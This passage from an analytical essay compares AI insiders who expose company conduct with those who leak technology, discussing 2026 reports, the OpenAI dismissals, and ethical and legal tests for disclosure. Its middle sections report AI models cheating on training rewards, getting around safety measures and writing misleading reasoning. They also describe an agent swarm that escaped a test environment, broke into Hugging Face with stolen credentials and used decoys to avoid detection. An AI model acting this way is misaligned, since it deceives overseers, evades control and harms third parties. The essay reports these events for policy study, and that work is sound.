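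AIWI records that Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it. Attorneys general from 44 states wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry. Like the Verizon order that Snowden leaked, the document was strong evidence because it was an official decision in writing. It would have been almost useless to a rival building a chatbot.

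In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut its safety evaluations of major models from months to days. Testers said that when they previously had six months, they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. They also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released.

Eight people gave the account, and METR, which had tested OpenAI's models from outside, corroborated it, making it harder to dismiss than the word of a single anonymous tester. Several witnesses and an outside evaluator can therefore provide some of the evidence that a leaked document would. The testers revealed that dangerous capabilities could take months to find. Readers could use that fact to judge a test that lasts days, without needing instructions for producing those capabilities. AIWI says the story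 prompted scrutiny in Congress but records no change in how long OpenAI spent on testing.

AIWI lists what followed each story, some of which might have happened anyway. Meta's revision of its rules is the best evidence of a direct effect because Meta changed the document the employee had leaked.

### What lists of whistleblowers leave out

These 16 cases don't show that AI insiders almost never leak technology, because AIWI was looking for people who had raised concerns. It would have had little reason to include someone who posted a model on a message board without explanation. A list of Manhattan Project whistleblowers would likewise have left out Fuchs and Hall.

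Nobody has measured how often principled insiders choose each kind of disclosure. That would require counting the people who object to their company's secrecy and can copy its weights, then finding out what each of them did. AIWI's record shows only that insiders can often expose conduct without releasing technology, and that doing so sometimes works.

The same problem affects research on whistleblowers' motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

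Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves as selfless. To allow for this, the researchers compared several accounts of each case and considered the incentives of others, such as colleagues who stayed silent. They marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was weak.

The researchers found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases and could not tell in the other four. Ten whistleblowers also had a grudge and eight had a financial motive. These motives often overlapped. They were confident that two people had acted for moral reasons alone, but the number could be as high as eleven.

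Insiders who act on principle alone may therefore be fairly rare. Many people who expose wrongdoing are both sincere and angry, so a grudge doesn't prove that someone's principles are fake. Snowden's reprimand shortly before his mass downloads would not make him unusual in this group.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside. Transformer's writer, a journalist who covered Snowden's documents for the Guardian, has also found that most sources approach the press only as a last resort. The Right to Warn signatories' willingness to start with official channels therefore looks like normal behaviour for whistleblowers as well as a tactical concession. Beri and Baker found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and that about half damaged their careers.

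The sample is small and includes only people whose reports succeeded, most of them famous. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which is probably lower than the true share. The sample also has little evidence on who leaks technology, because the people who compiled the lists were looking for whistleblowers rather than spies. Fuchs and Hall had strong moral motives too, so even if whistleblowers act from conviction, it doesn't follow that people with convictions prefer exposing wrongdoing to handing over technology.

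### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, Axios reported that more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had said the companies were withholding models far more powerful than any they had released (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely.

The public already knew that such models existed. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also caused serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. The sources added that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff disagreed about what to do.

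Some of the trouble came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it try different approaches and rewarding it when it passes a test. More capable models are also better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes omitted this reasoning or made it misleading. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

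Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Insiders also debated whether the companies should use future frontier models internally and never release them. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

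These sources told outsiders what was at stake without leaking the model weights. A leak would have defeated the purpose of speaking out. They feared what would happen if the companies released the models, and a leak would have released them without company monitoring or any way to withdraw them. It would also have ended the internal debate the sources were trying to influence.

The companies' replies were fairly conciliatory. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

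Neither reply, as Mills reports it, denied that the companies had stronger models or trouble controlling them. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". This support matters because readers could not check the sources' claims. Mills named none of the sources, and some may have known about the tests only second-hand. Their wish for anonymity is understandable, since OpenAI had dismissed three researchers the month before.

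The headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which overstated the evidence in the article, since some insiders thought the problems were fixable. To judge how serious the danger was, an outsider would want the test results or a report from an outside evaluator with access to the models. Either would disclose more than the sources did, but much less than a leak of the weights.

The Axios report is good evidence of how people behave when they think a model is too dangerous to release, but weaker evidence of how they behave when they object to a company keeping a powerful model to itself. One proposal under discussion was for a few companies to keep the most capable models in-house and sell outsiders only limited products based on them. Someone who feared monopoly, as Hall did, would see that proposal as the danger and would not have the same reason to keep the weights secret.

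### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, the public gradually learned, from official statements and anonymous sources, that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December, the NSA urged organisations to strengthen their security because of recent discoveries affecting some systems in use. The next day, the New York Times reported that weeks earlier the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA.

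On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

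The companies disclosed the problem much as a researcher privately reports a software flaw. But a software maker can fix a flaw with an update, whereas a weakness in the mathematics may force users to switch to a different system. The two companies had planned to take several years to switch, and even on the faster schedule they announced, they would finish in the first half of 2027. Their methods could therefore remain dangerous for much longer than the details of an ordinary software flaw.

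The companies and the government kept secret which standards were affected and whether the discoveries had broken or only weakened them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how this secrecy led to increasingly alarming rumours, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cryptocurrency markets also suffered.

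Anonymous sources then gave the New York Times some of the missing details. They said the models had found a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects secure websites, messages and banking apps. Tangermann (2026) recounts in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* that the weakness affected only a weaker version of the method. The companies had declined to publish such dates, but the sources said Anthropic had known since at least October and OpenAI had replicated the finding in November.

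Naming elliptic curve cryptography carries some risk because it shows other researchers where to look, and a rival with a capable AI model might quickly use the hint. But it is so widely used that anyone hunting for weaknesses would probably have examined it already. Naming it also helped organisations decide what to replace first and made some of the wilder rumours less believable. The sources probably gave away a little useful technical information, but much less than if they had revealed the method of attack.

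Other disclosures concerned the government's conduct. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all three companies paused.

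VandeHei also reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's approach. Voters and legislators can debate whether an intelligence agency should have this role without knowing the mathematics, so this part of the story disclosed conduct with very little technical risk.

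The NSA disputed reports of a pause, telling the New York Times that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies to defend against the threat (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency had asked the companies to stop one line of research temporarily.

The anonymous sources in the cryptography stories may have been government officials rather than AI company staff, so the stories are weaker evidence about company insiders than the November report. That distinction may soon matter less, because the NSA was considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, including security clearances for company employees, according to a Reuters report cited by Tangermann. A researcher who accepted a clearance and later objected to the secrecy would be in a position much closer to Ellsberg's.

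## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they denied. Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work, and some of the disputed information reportedly concerned how OpenAI's systems are built. Evaluators may need that kind of information to judge whether a system is safe, so a disclosure about conduct is unusually hard to separate from a transfer of technology in this case.

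### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

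Outsiders learned a good deal from the investigation. Blumenthal (2026), one of the senators who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He noted that the agents had set up their own message board and that some had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys so the rest could avoid detection.

But OpenAI gave the investigators data on only one week of the operation, Blumenthal wrote, citing the New York Times. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website. OpenAI had reportedly known about the site for months without disclosing it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

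On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Both lost their jobs within three weeks of Altman's promise.

### What OpenAI said

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report from the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models.

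That could mean very different things. Nolan, describing the same report, writes that the information related to "the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure", which might include how the company runs and monitors its agents. METR would almost certainly have had to learn how a test environment worked to explain how agents escaped from it. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) refers to suspected leaks of model designs. The design of a new model would be much more useful to a competitor, though far less useful than the weights.

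More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, were set to delete automatically. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to protect legitimate conversations if a phone is stolen. The setting makes it harder to prove what the three did or did not share. Redwood had an authorised part in the Hugging Face investigation, but this would not have entitled Greenblatt to hear about everything else at OpenAI.

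OpenAI had other reasons to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

OpenAI denied that it was punishing dissent. In a statement on 9 October, which CBS News quotes in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

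OpenAI's statements leave METR's part in the dismissals unclear. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was at least part of the problem.

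### What the three answered

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October by publishing *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Each also posted a short account on X.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three added that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them. This is plausible, but if the rules were changing that quickly, he could have acted in good faith and still shared something the company had not cleared.

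Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still tell what a model is doing and why. He said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. "I never shared company IP," he wrote. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The board members and managers could confirm or deny most of this. If it is accurate, Balesni took the precautions a careful intermediary would take, but before the material left the company.

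Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, said OpenAI's complaint against her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The three said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. If this account is accurate, her case has little to do with leaking, because someone secretly collecting documents would not have reported herself.

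The three also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they never had a chance to respond.

The three ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations but insisted that its policies had been clear, while the three said employees were having to guess what was allowed. Publishing the relevant rules would help settle that disagreement.

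### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company may have good reasons to say little, since describing the information could leak it again and employers are usually cautious about discussing people they have dismissed. But it could name the policies without revealing any secrets, which would help the remaining staff avoid breaking them.

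On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it had fired them for it. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They pointed out, as Constantin reports, that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had told executives that the company was doing too little to monitor its latest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule.

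That exchange helps explain why safety staff might value outside evaluators, who do not depend on the company's release schedule in the same way, but it does not show that Korbak or Balesni did nothing wrong.

### The leak about model design

A separate leak had already made OpenAI's technical secrets a sensitive subject. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The article raised concerns that the new design made it harder to supervise the model by reading its written reasoning.

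The three denied being the source and said they did not know who was. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the story because it "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on models that people cannot monitor. This argument is sensible, but it does not prove that they were not the source. No public evidence connects them to the article.

Whoever the source was, the leak was a mixed disclosure. The public learned of a safety decision, OpenAI's plan to release a model that people would find harder to supervise. Rivals learned that a leading company thought a particular technique was worth using. AI researchers have many more ideas than they can test at scale, so learning which one a competitor chose can save them time and money. Judge Warren had a similar worry about Morland's hydrogen bomb article. OpenAI's rivals would still have to make the technique work, so this leak gave away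 much less than a leak of the model's weights would have.

The article could also have encouraged companies to abandon restraint. A company may agree to avoid a risky design if it believes its competitors will avoid it too, and a report that one of them has already adopted the design gives it a reason to go ahead. The three probably meant this when they said the article had undermined their work. But legislators and the public cannot press companies to avoid a design they have never heard of.

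The source could have disclosed the safety problem without revealing the technique by saying only that OpenAI's next model would be harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed much the same thing two days later, when it released Astra and acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable". Senator Blumenthal quoted that admission in his letter to Altman, citing a public post by Korbak, who still worked at the company, and asked why OpenAI had released the model anyway. The admission was enough for him to challenge the decision, although his letter also discussed the technical changes.

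Before the release, people would have been less likely to believe the same sentence from an anonymous employee. Technical detail would have made the claim more credible, but a reporter could have shown that detail to an expert without publishing it, as the Sunday Times could have done with Vanunu's flow rates. Even then, rivals would have learned that OpenAI had probably changed something about how its models reason. When a safety problem comes from the design, any honest description of it is likely to reveal some technical information.

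### Whether they were whistleblowers

Casar reacted to the first reports by writing, "This looks like they’re firing whistleblowers. What are they hiding?" In comments that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he had no firm opinion because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. He doubted that the law protected them, since California protects disclosures to the government or within the company but not to private groups. He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private groups, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

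Bullock's position is reasonable as a general rule. If employees could hand secrets to any private group they considered responsible, a company would have no control over who received its technology, and some of those groups would guard it poorly. The argument is weaker when the company has invited the group in, as OpenAI had with METR and Redwood. The invitation still had limits, and nobody outside the dispute knows whether the three exceeded them.

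Casar's defence of the three also differs from their own. Whistleblowers reveal something their employer wants to hide, while Korbak and Balesni said they were talking to outsiders with their employer's approval. If that is true, they were not leakers, and their complaint is that OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. If they went beyond their instructions, they would be whistleblowers only if they had revealed wrongdoing or danger, and nobody has publicly shown that they did. Nolan points out that the information may have been unrelated to the incidents OpenAI was slow to disclose.

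Another possibility is that OpenAI was punishing them for their public statements. CNBC reported that all three had posted in September about safety concerns or the need to slow AI development. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for such a slowdown, so holding that view can't have been enough to get someone fired. The three were more prominent than most of the signatories, as Wang had coined the term "pacing" for the idea, and the timing is suspicious, but this is not strong evidence of retaliation without the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

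Even the most serious version of the accusation is very different from what Fuchs and Hall did when they gave a weapon design to a government that wanted to build the weapon. Korbak and his colleagues allegedly gave technical information to people who wanted to assess its risks. The disclosure would still matter if the recipients stored the information badly or passed it on, but a safety group that learns how a model is designed is unlikely to train a copy.

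### Outside evaluators as a middle route

An outside evaluator can be an excellent intermediary. METR's staff can understand technical records that most reporters could not, and they can publish their conclusions without publishing the records. A recent METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The public could debate that finding without learning how to reproduce Anthropic's models.

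The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. But the access is narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot it agreed to, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

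Writer Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but he concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules about talking to staff matter most to a potential whistleblower. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee cannot confidentially report something that managers are hiding if the assessors have to tell the company first.

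These rules do reduce the risk that an employee will pass on a model design in a private chat, and they might have protected Korbak by making clear what he could discuss. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that executives ignored a warning. Knowing about the warning would not help anyone attack the company, and a delay would mainly give executives time to prepare a defence.

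Evaluators with this kind of access can therefore check a company's claims about subjects it has agreed to open up, but they are poorly placed to expose something it is determined to hide. The dismissals may also have made staff more reluctant to use even the approved route. The evidence for this reluctance comes mainly from the three themselves, and more than two dozen sources still spoke to Axios about withheld models in November.

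## When ethics and law allow a disclosure

An insider can be morally justified in revealing a secret and still go to prison for it. Philosophers and lawyers have developed several tests for when such a disclosure is justified, mostly with government secrets in mind. All of these tests make exposing wrongdoing much easier to justify than handing over a technology. The difference matters far less in American criminal law.

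### Four tests

Delmas argues that citizens of a democracy have a moral duty to respect how it allocates power, including the power to decide what stays secret. Leaking breaches that duty, so it is wrong unless something outweighs the duty. An "informational deficit" can outweigh it. Such a deficit exists when the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets stricter conditions because he worries more about the leakers, whom nobody elects. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that unauthorised disclosures are the only credible check on the executive, because legislators and judges depend on it for information and so cannot reliably detect what it hides.

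Benkler, a legal scholar, proposes a defence for people charged in American courts with leaking. He models it on the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. The Tshwane Principles, which civil society groups and legal experts drafted as guidance for lawmakers, would protect government staff and contractors from punishment. Neither proposal is binding law.

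| Test | What the disclosure must reveal | Harm and limits | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delmas | Serious government wrongdoing, or policies the public ought to know about and debate | Serious precautions, such as editing the material and choosing recipients carefully | Try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless |
| Sagar | Abuse of public authority, shown by clear and convincing evidence | No disproportionate threat to public safety; release as little as possible | Disclosers identify themselves |
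| Benkler | What could reasonably be seen as substantial illegality, or systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance | Reasonable steps to reduce harm; the government can then try to prove that the harm outweighs the benefit | Use a channel likely to reach the public |
| Tshwane Principles | Wrongdoing in a listed category | No more than reasonably necessary; a reasonable belief that the public interest outweighs the harm | Try internal or oversight bodies first, with exceptions |

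The Tshwane Principles list categories of wrongdoing that include crimes, human rights violations, corruption, dangers to public health and safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these. A separate list covers what a state may keep secret, such as current defence plans and the production and capabilities of its weapons. The lists can overlap, since a document about a weapon may also prove a crime. Someone who disclosed such a document could still qualify for protection, whatever its classification, if they met the other conditions.

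Benkler adapts the list into subjects on which a court would presume that disclosure served the public. One is deception in decisions to use military force or acquire weapons of mass destruction, which covers Ellsberg's disclosure and arguably Vanunu's. Benkler would also treat later reforms as evidence. If Congress passed a law in response to a leak, that would establish that the leaker had reasonably thought the public should know. This rule would help Snowden, but a leaker cannot know in advance what Congress will do.

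### Ellsberg and Hall under the tests

Ellsberg does well on all four because he exposed official deception about a war, tried Congress first and held back the volumes on peace talks. Sagar's conditions are the hardest for him to meet because he released so much, but a shorter record might not have proved a pattern. He also publicly took responsibility about two weeks after the first article appeared. Benkler calls him "the paradigm case of defensible whistleblowing".

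Theodore Hall fails all four tests. He told the public nothing, so he did not remedy the kind of informational deficit Delmas describes. Sagar requires clear evidence of abuse, and Hall could not have had any, because he feared what some future American government might do. A bomb design reveals none of the wrongs on the Tshwane list. Benkler's defence would exclude Hall because he went to a foreign government in secret.

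Benkler's defence would also exclude someone who secretly gave Moscow a memo about American policy, so that last failure has nothing to do with technology. But if Hall had given the bomb design to an American newspaper and signed his name, he would have used a public channel and identified himself, and still exposed no wrongdoing.

In 1984, Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He said he wanted to persuade Americans to spend more on their military. Benkler would deny him the legal defence even if he was sincere, because the photographs showed no wrongdoing by the American government. A court sentenced Morison to two years in prison, and President Clinton later pardoned him.

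### Which condition matters most

Requiring evidence of wrongdoing rules out most pure capability disclosures but helps less with mixed ones. Suppose an NSA employee had published EternalBlue, the Windows hacking tool, to show that the agency was hoarding software flaws. The public ought to be able to debate a policy that leaves its own computers exposed, so the employee could meet Delmas's condition about what the disclosure reveals. But the employee would fail Delmas's condition about minimising harm, because an internal policy document could have exposed the hoarding without giving anyone the tool.

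Limiting what is released is the most useful condition in the difficult cases because it is easier to judge whether proving an accusation requires the dangerous material than to predict the harm from releasing it. An employee who has no idea who might use a hacking tool can still tell whether a memo is enough to prove the accusation. Weighing the benefits against the harm would probably give the same answer, but it requires predicting the harm first.

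Benkler is relatively lenient about leakers who copy everything. He accepts that this is often faster and harder to detect than selecting files, and would let a leaker reduce the harm by choosing a news organisation that can handle a large archive responsibly. Snowden's archives are harder to defend under Sagar's conditions, because they included blueprints that Snowden did not want anyone to publish.

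Benkler's rule about harm also works poorly for technology. Once a defendant had shown wrongdoing and reasonable precautions, the government would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the harm was "specific, imminent, and substantial". This is a sensible response to officials who exaggerate harm, as they did about the Pentagon Papers. But it has the same weakness as the tests that Supreme Court justices proposed in that case, because the harm from a weapon design could be enormous without being imminent. Benkler would also let very serious wrongdoing make up for weak precautions, so someone who exposed a grave crime and released a usable design with it might be acquitted. An exception for severe and irreversible harm would fix this.

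### When the wrong is exclusive possession

Hall could object that all these tests assume the problem is public ignorance, when his complaint was the American monopoly itself.

Delmas's first condition comes closest to allowing someone to leak the technology itself, because it covers both wrongdoing and policies that the public ought to debate. A decision to keep a powerful technology from everyone else could be such a policy. But people can debate that decision without having the technology, as long as they know about the decision. If they already know, as they did after Hiroshima, they do not need a leaker to inform them.

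A better argument would rest on protecting people from attack rather than on the public's right to know. Delmas thinks a tyranny's allocation of power deserves little or no respect. She builds on Lee's work on treason, and notes that Lee believes even treason and espionage are sometimes justified. If Nazi Germany had been close to completing an atomic bomb, a German physicist who gave the design to the Allies would have had a strong case on that ground.

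An insider who relied on this argument would have to show that the owner was likely to do grave harm with its monopoly, that nothing less dangerous would prevent that harm, and that the recipient could be trusted with the technology. Hall could not show any of this convincingly, because the United States was a democracy, he had tried nothing else, and he gave the design to Stalin.

The argument is easier to make for a harmless technology. If a company had a cheap cure for a disease and refused to sell it or let anyone else make it, an employee who published the recipe would be giving people what they needed, with little danger to anyone. The employee might still be breaking the law and a promise. But the comparison suggests that the main moral objection to what Hall did is the danger of the bomb, not the transfer itself.

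An employee also owes a company less deference than a citizen owes a democratic government, because nobody elected the company's managers. Breaking a company's secrecy rules is therefore easier to justify. This argument applies less to the laws that protect companies' secrets, since elected legislators wrote them, and it does not make a dangerous technology any safer to release.

### Whether an insider can judge the harm

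Sagar's main objection to leakers is that an insider sees only some of the relevant information. A document that looks harmless may expose a source when an enemy combines it with something the insider has never seen, and a policy that looks abusive may have a good explanation in another file. The public cannot easily check the insider's judgment either, because the evidence is secret. Partly for this reason, he wants insiders who disclose secrets to identify themselves so that others can examine their motives. He recognises that most stay anonymous because they fear retaliation, and advises the public to treat anonymous leaks sceptically.

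Delmas replies that people keep the right to judge an order or law that seems wrong, including a secrecy rule. She adds that past leakers mostly revealed things that almost anyone would agree the public should have known. According to a documentary she cites, most NSA employees who knew about the domestic surveillance programme opposed it. She thinks the risk from deluded leakers is "next to null" if they try lawful routes and take precautions.

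She also defends anonymity, because people who identify themselves can be ruined. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and both congressional intelligence committees before he gave a newspaper unclassified information. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before his trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

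In reply to Sagar, Benkler argues that institutions misjudge too. People in a closed organisation reinforce one another's mistakes, and the official in charge of oversight may share them. He compares a leaker's conscience to an electric fuse, which blows when the system reaches a breaking point. Because officials know more than the leaker about possible harm, he would make the government prove the harm.

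These replies are persuasive when the leaked material is evidence of wrongdoing. Readers can see when a leaker exaggerates a memo's importance, and an editor can remove a name the leaker should have hidden. But "next to null" is too optimistic, because the precautions depend on the same judgment that Sagar doubts.

The replies are much weaker when someone leaks a technology. The leaker has to predict what strangers will do with it for years, and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. An insider who takes Sagar's objection seriously has good reason to release less, and to give it first to someone with more of the relevant information, such as an oversight body.

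### The Espionage Act

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give information about national defence to anyone not entitled to it, if the discloser has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act has no exception for revealing wrongdoing. Good motives are not a defence, and judges have generally kept juries from hearing about them. In Morison's case, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the Act applies to spies but not to people who leak to the press. Benkler calls his own proposal "a radical departure from existing law".

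The Act does distinguish between recipients. Giving defence information to a foreign government can lead to life imprisonment or execution, while the usual maximum for an unauthorised disclosure is ten years on each count. Congress also wrote special rules for some subjects. One section of the Act forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and the Atomic Energy Act, on which Judge Warren relied in the *Progressive* case, covers weapon designs. None of these rules protects a person who exposes wrongdoing, which is why Ellsberg could face 115 years in prison for giving newspapers a history of the Vietnam War.

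In practice, officials can consider the difference when they decide whom to charge, how severely to sentence and whom to pardon. Benkler reviewed 22 cases from the Second World War to Snowden and found that the outcomes mostly matched what his defence would have produced, though haphazardly. In 1942, for example, a naval officer named Morton Seligman leaked decoded Japanese messages to a reporter. The leak revealed no wrongdoing, and Japan could have learned from the published story that the United States had broken its codes. Even so, nobody prosecuted Seligman, though the navy refused to promote him.

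The Act would not automatically apply to an AI company's secrets, because they may have nothing to do with national defence. It could apply if a model were used for military or intelligence work. An employee who leaked the secret cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government might be at particular risk.

### Trade secrets

An employee who leaked a company's weights would more likely face trade-secret law, under which a jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding. The criminal offence requires that the person intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner. Someone who posted weights for everyone to use might deny having that intent, but the company could still sue.

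The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them when they include trade secrets in a lawsuit filed under seal.

This exception suits mixed disclosures because an official or lawyer can examine a complete technical document without revealing it to competitors. In principle it could cover weights, because it depends on the recipient and the purpose rather than the kind of secret. But it does not protect someone who breaks into a system to get the weights. Nor does it protect an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but legal, or one who goes to a journalist or a private evaluator.

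### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses dangers that are not illegal. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. As of that month, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

The new protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this term might include most staff whose work relates to safety, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. The protection excludes contractors and outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

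Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
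- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count under this wording. New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

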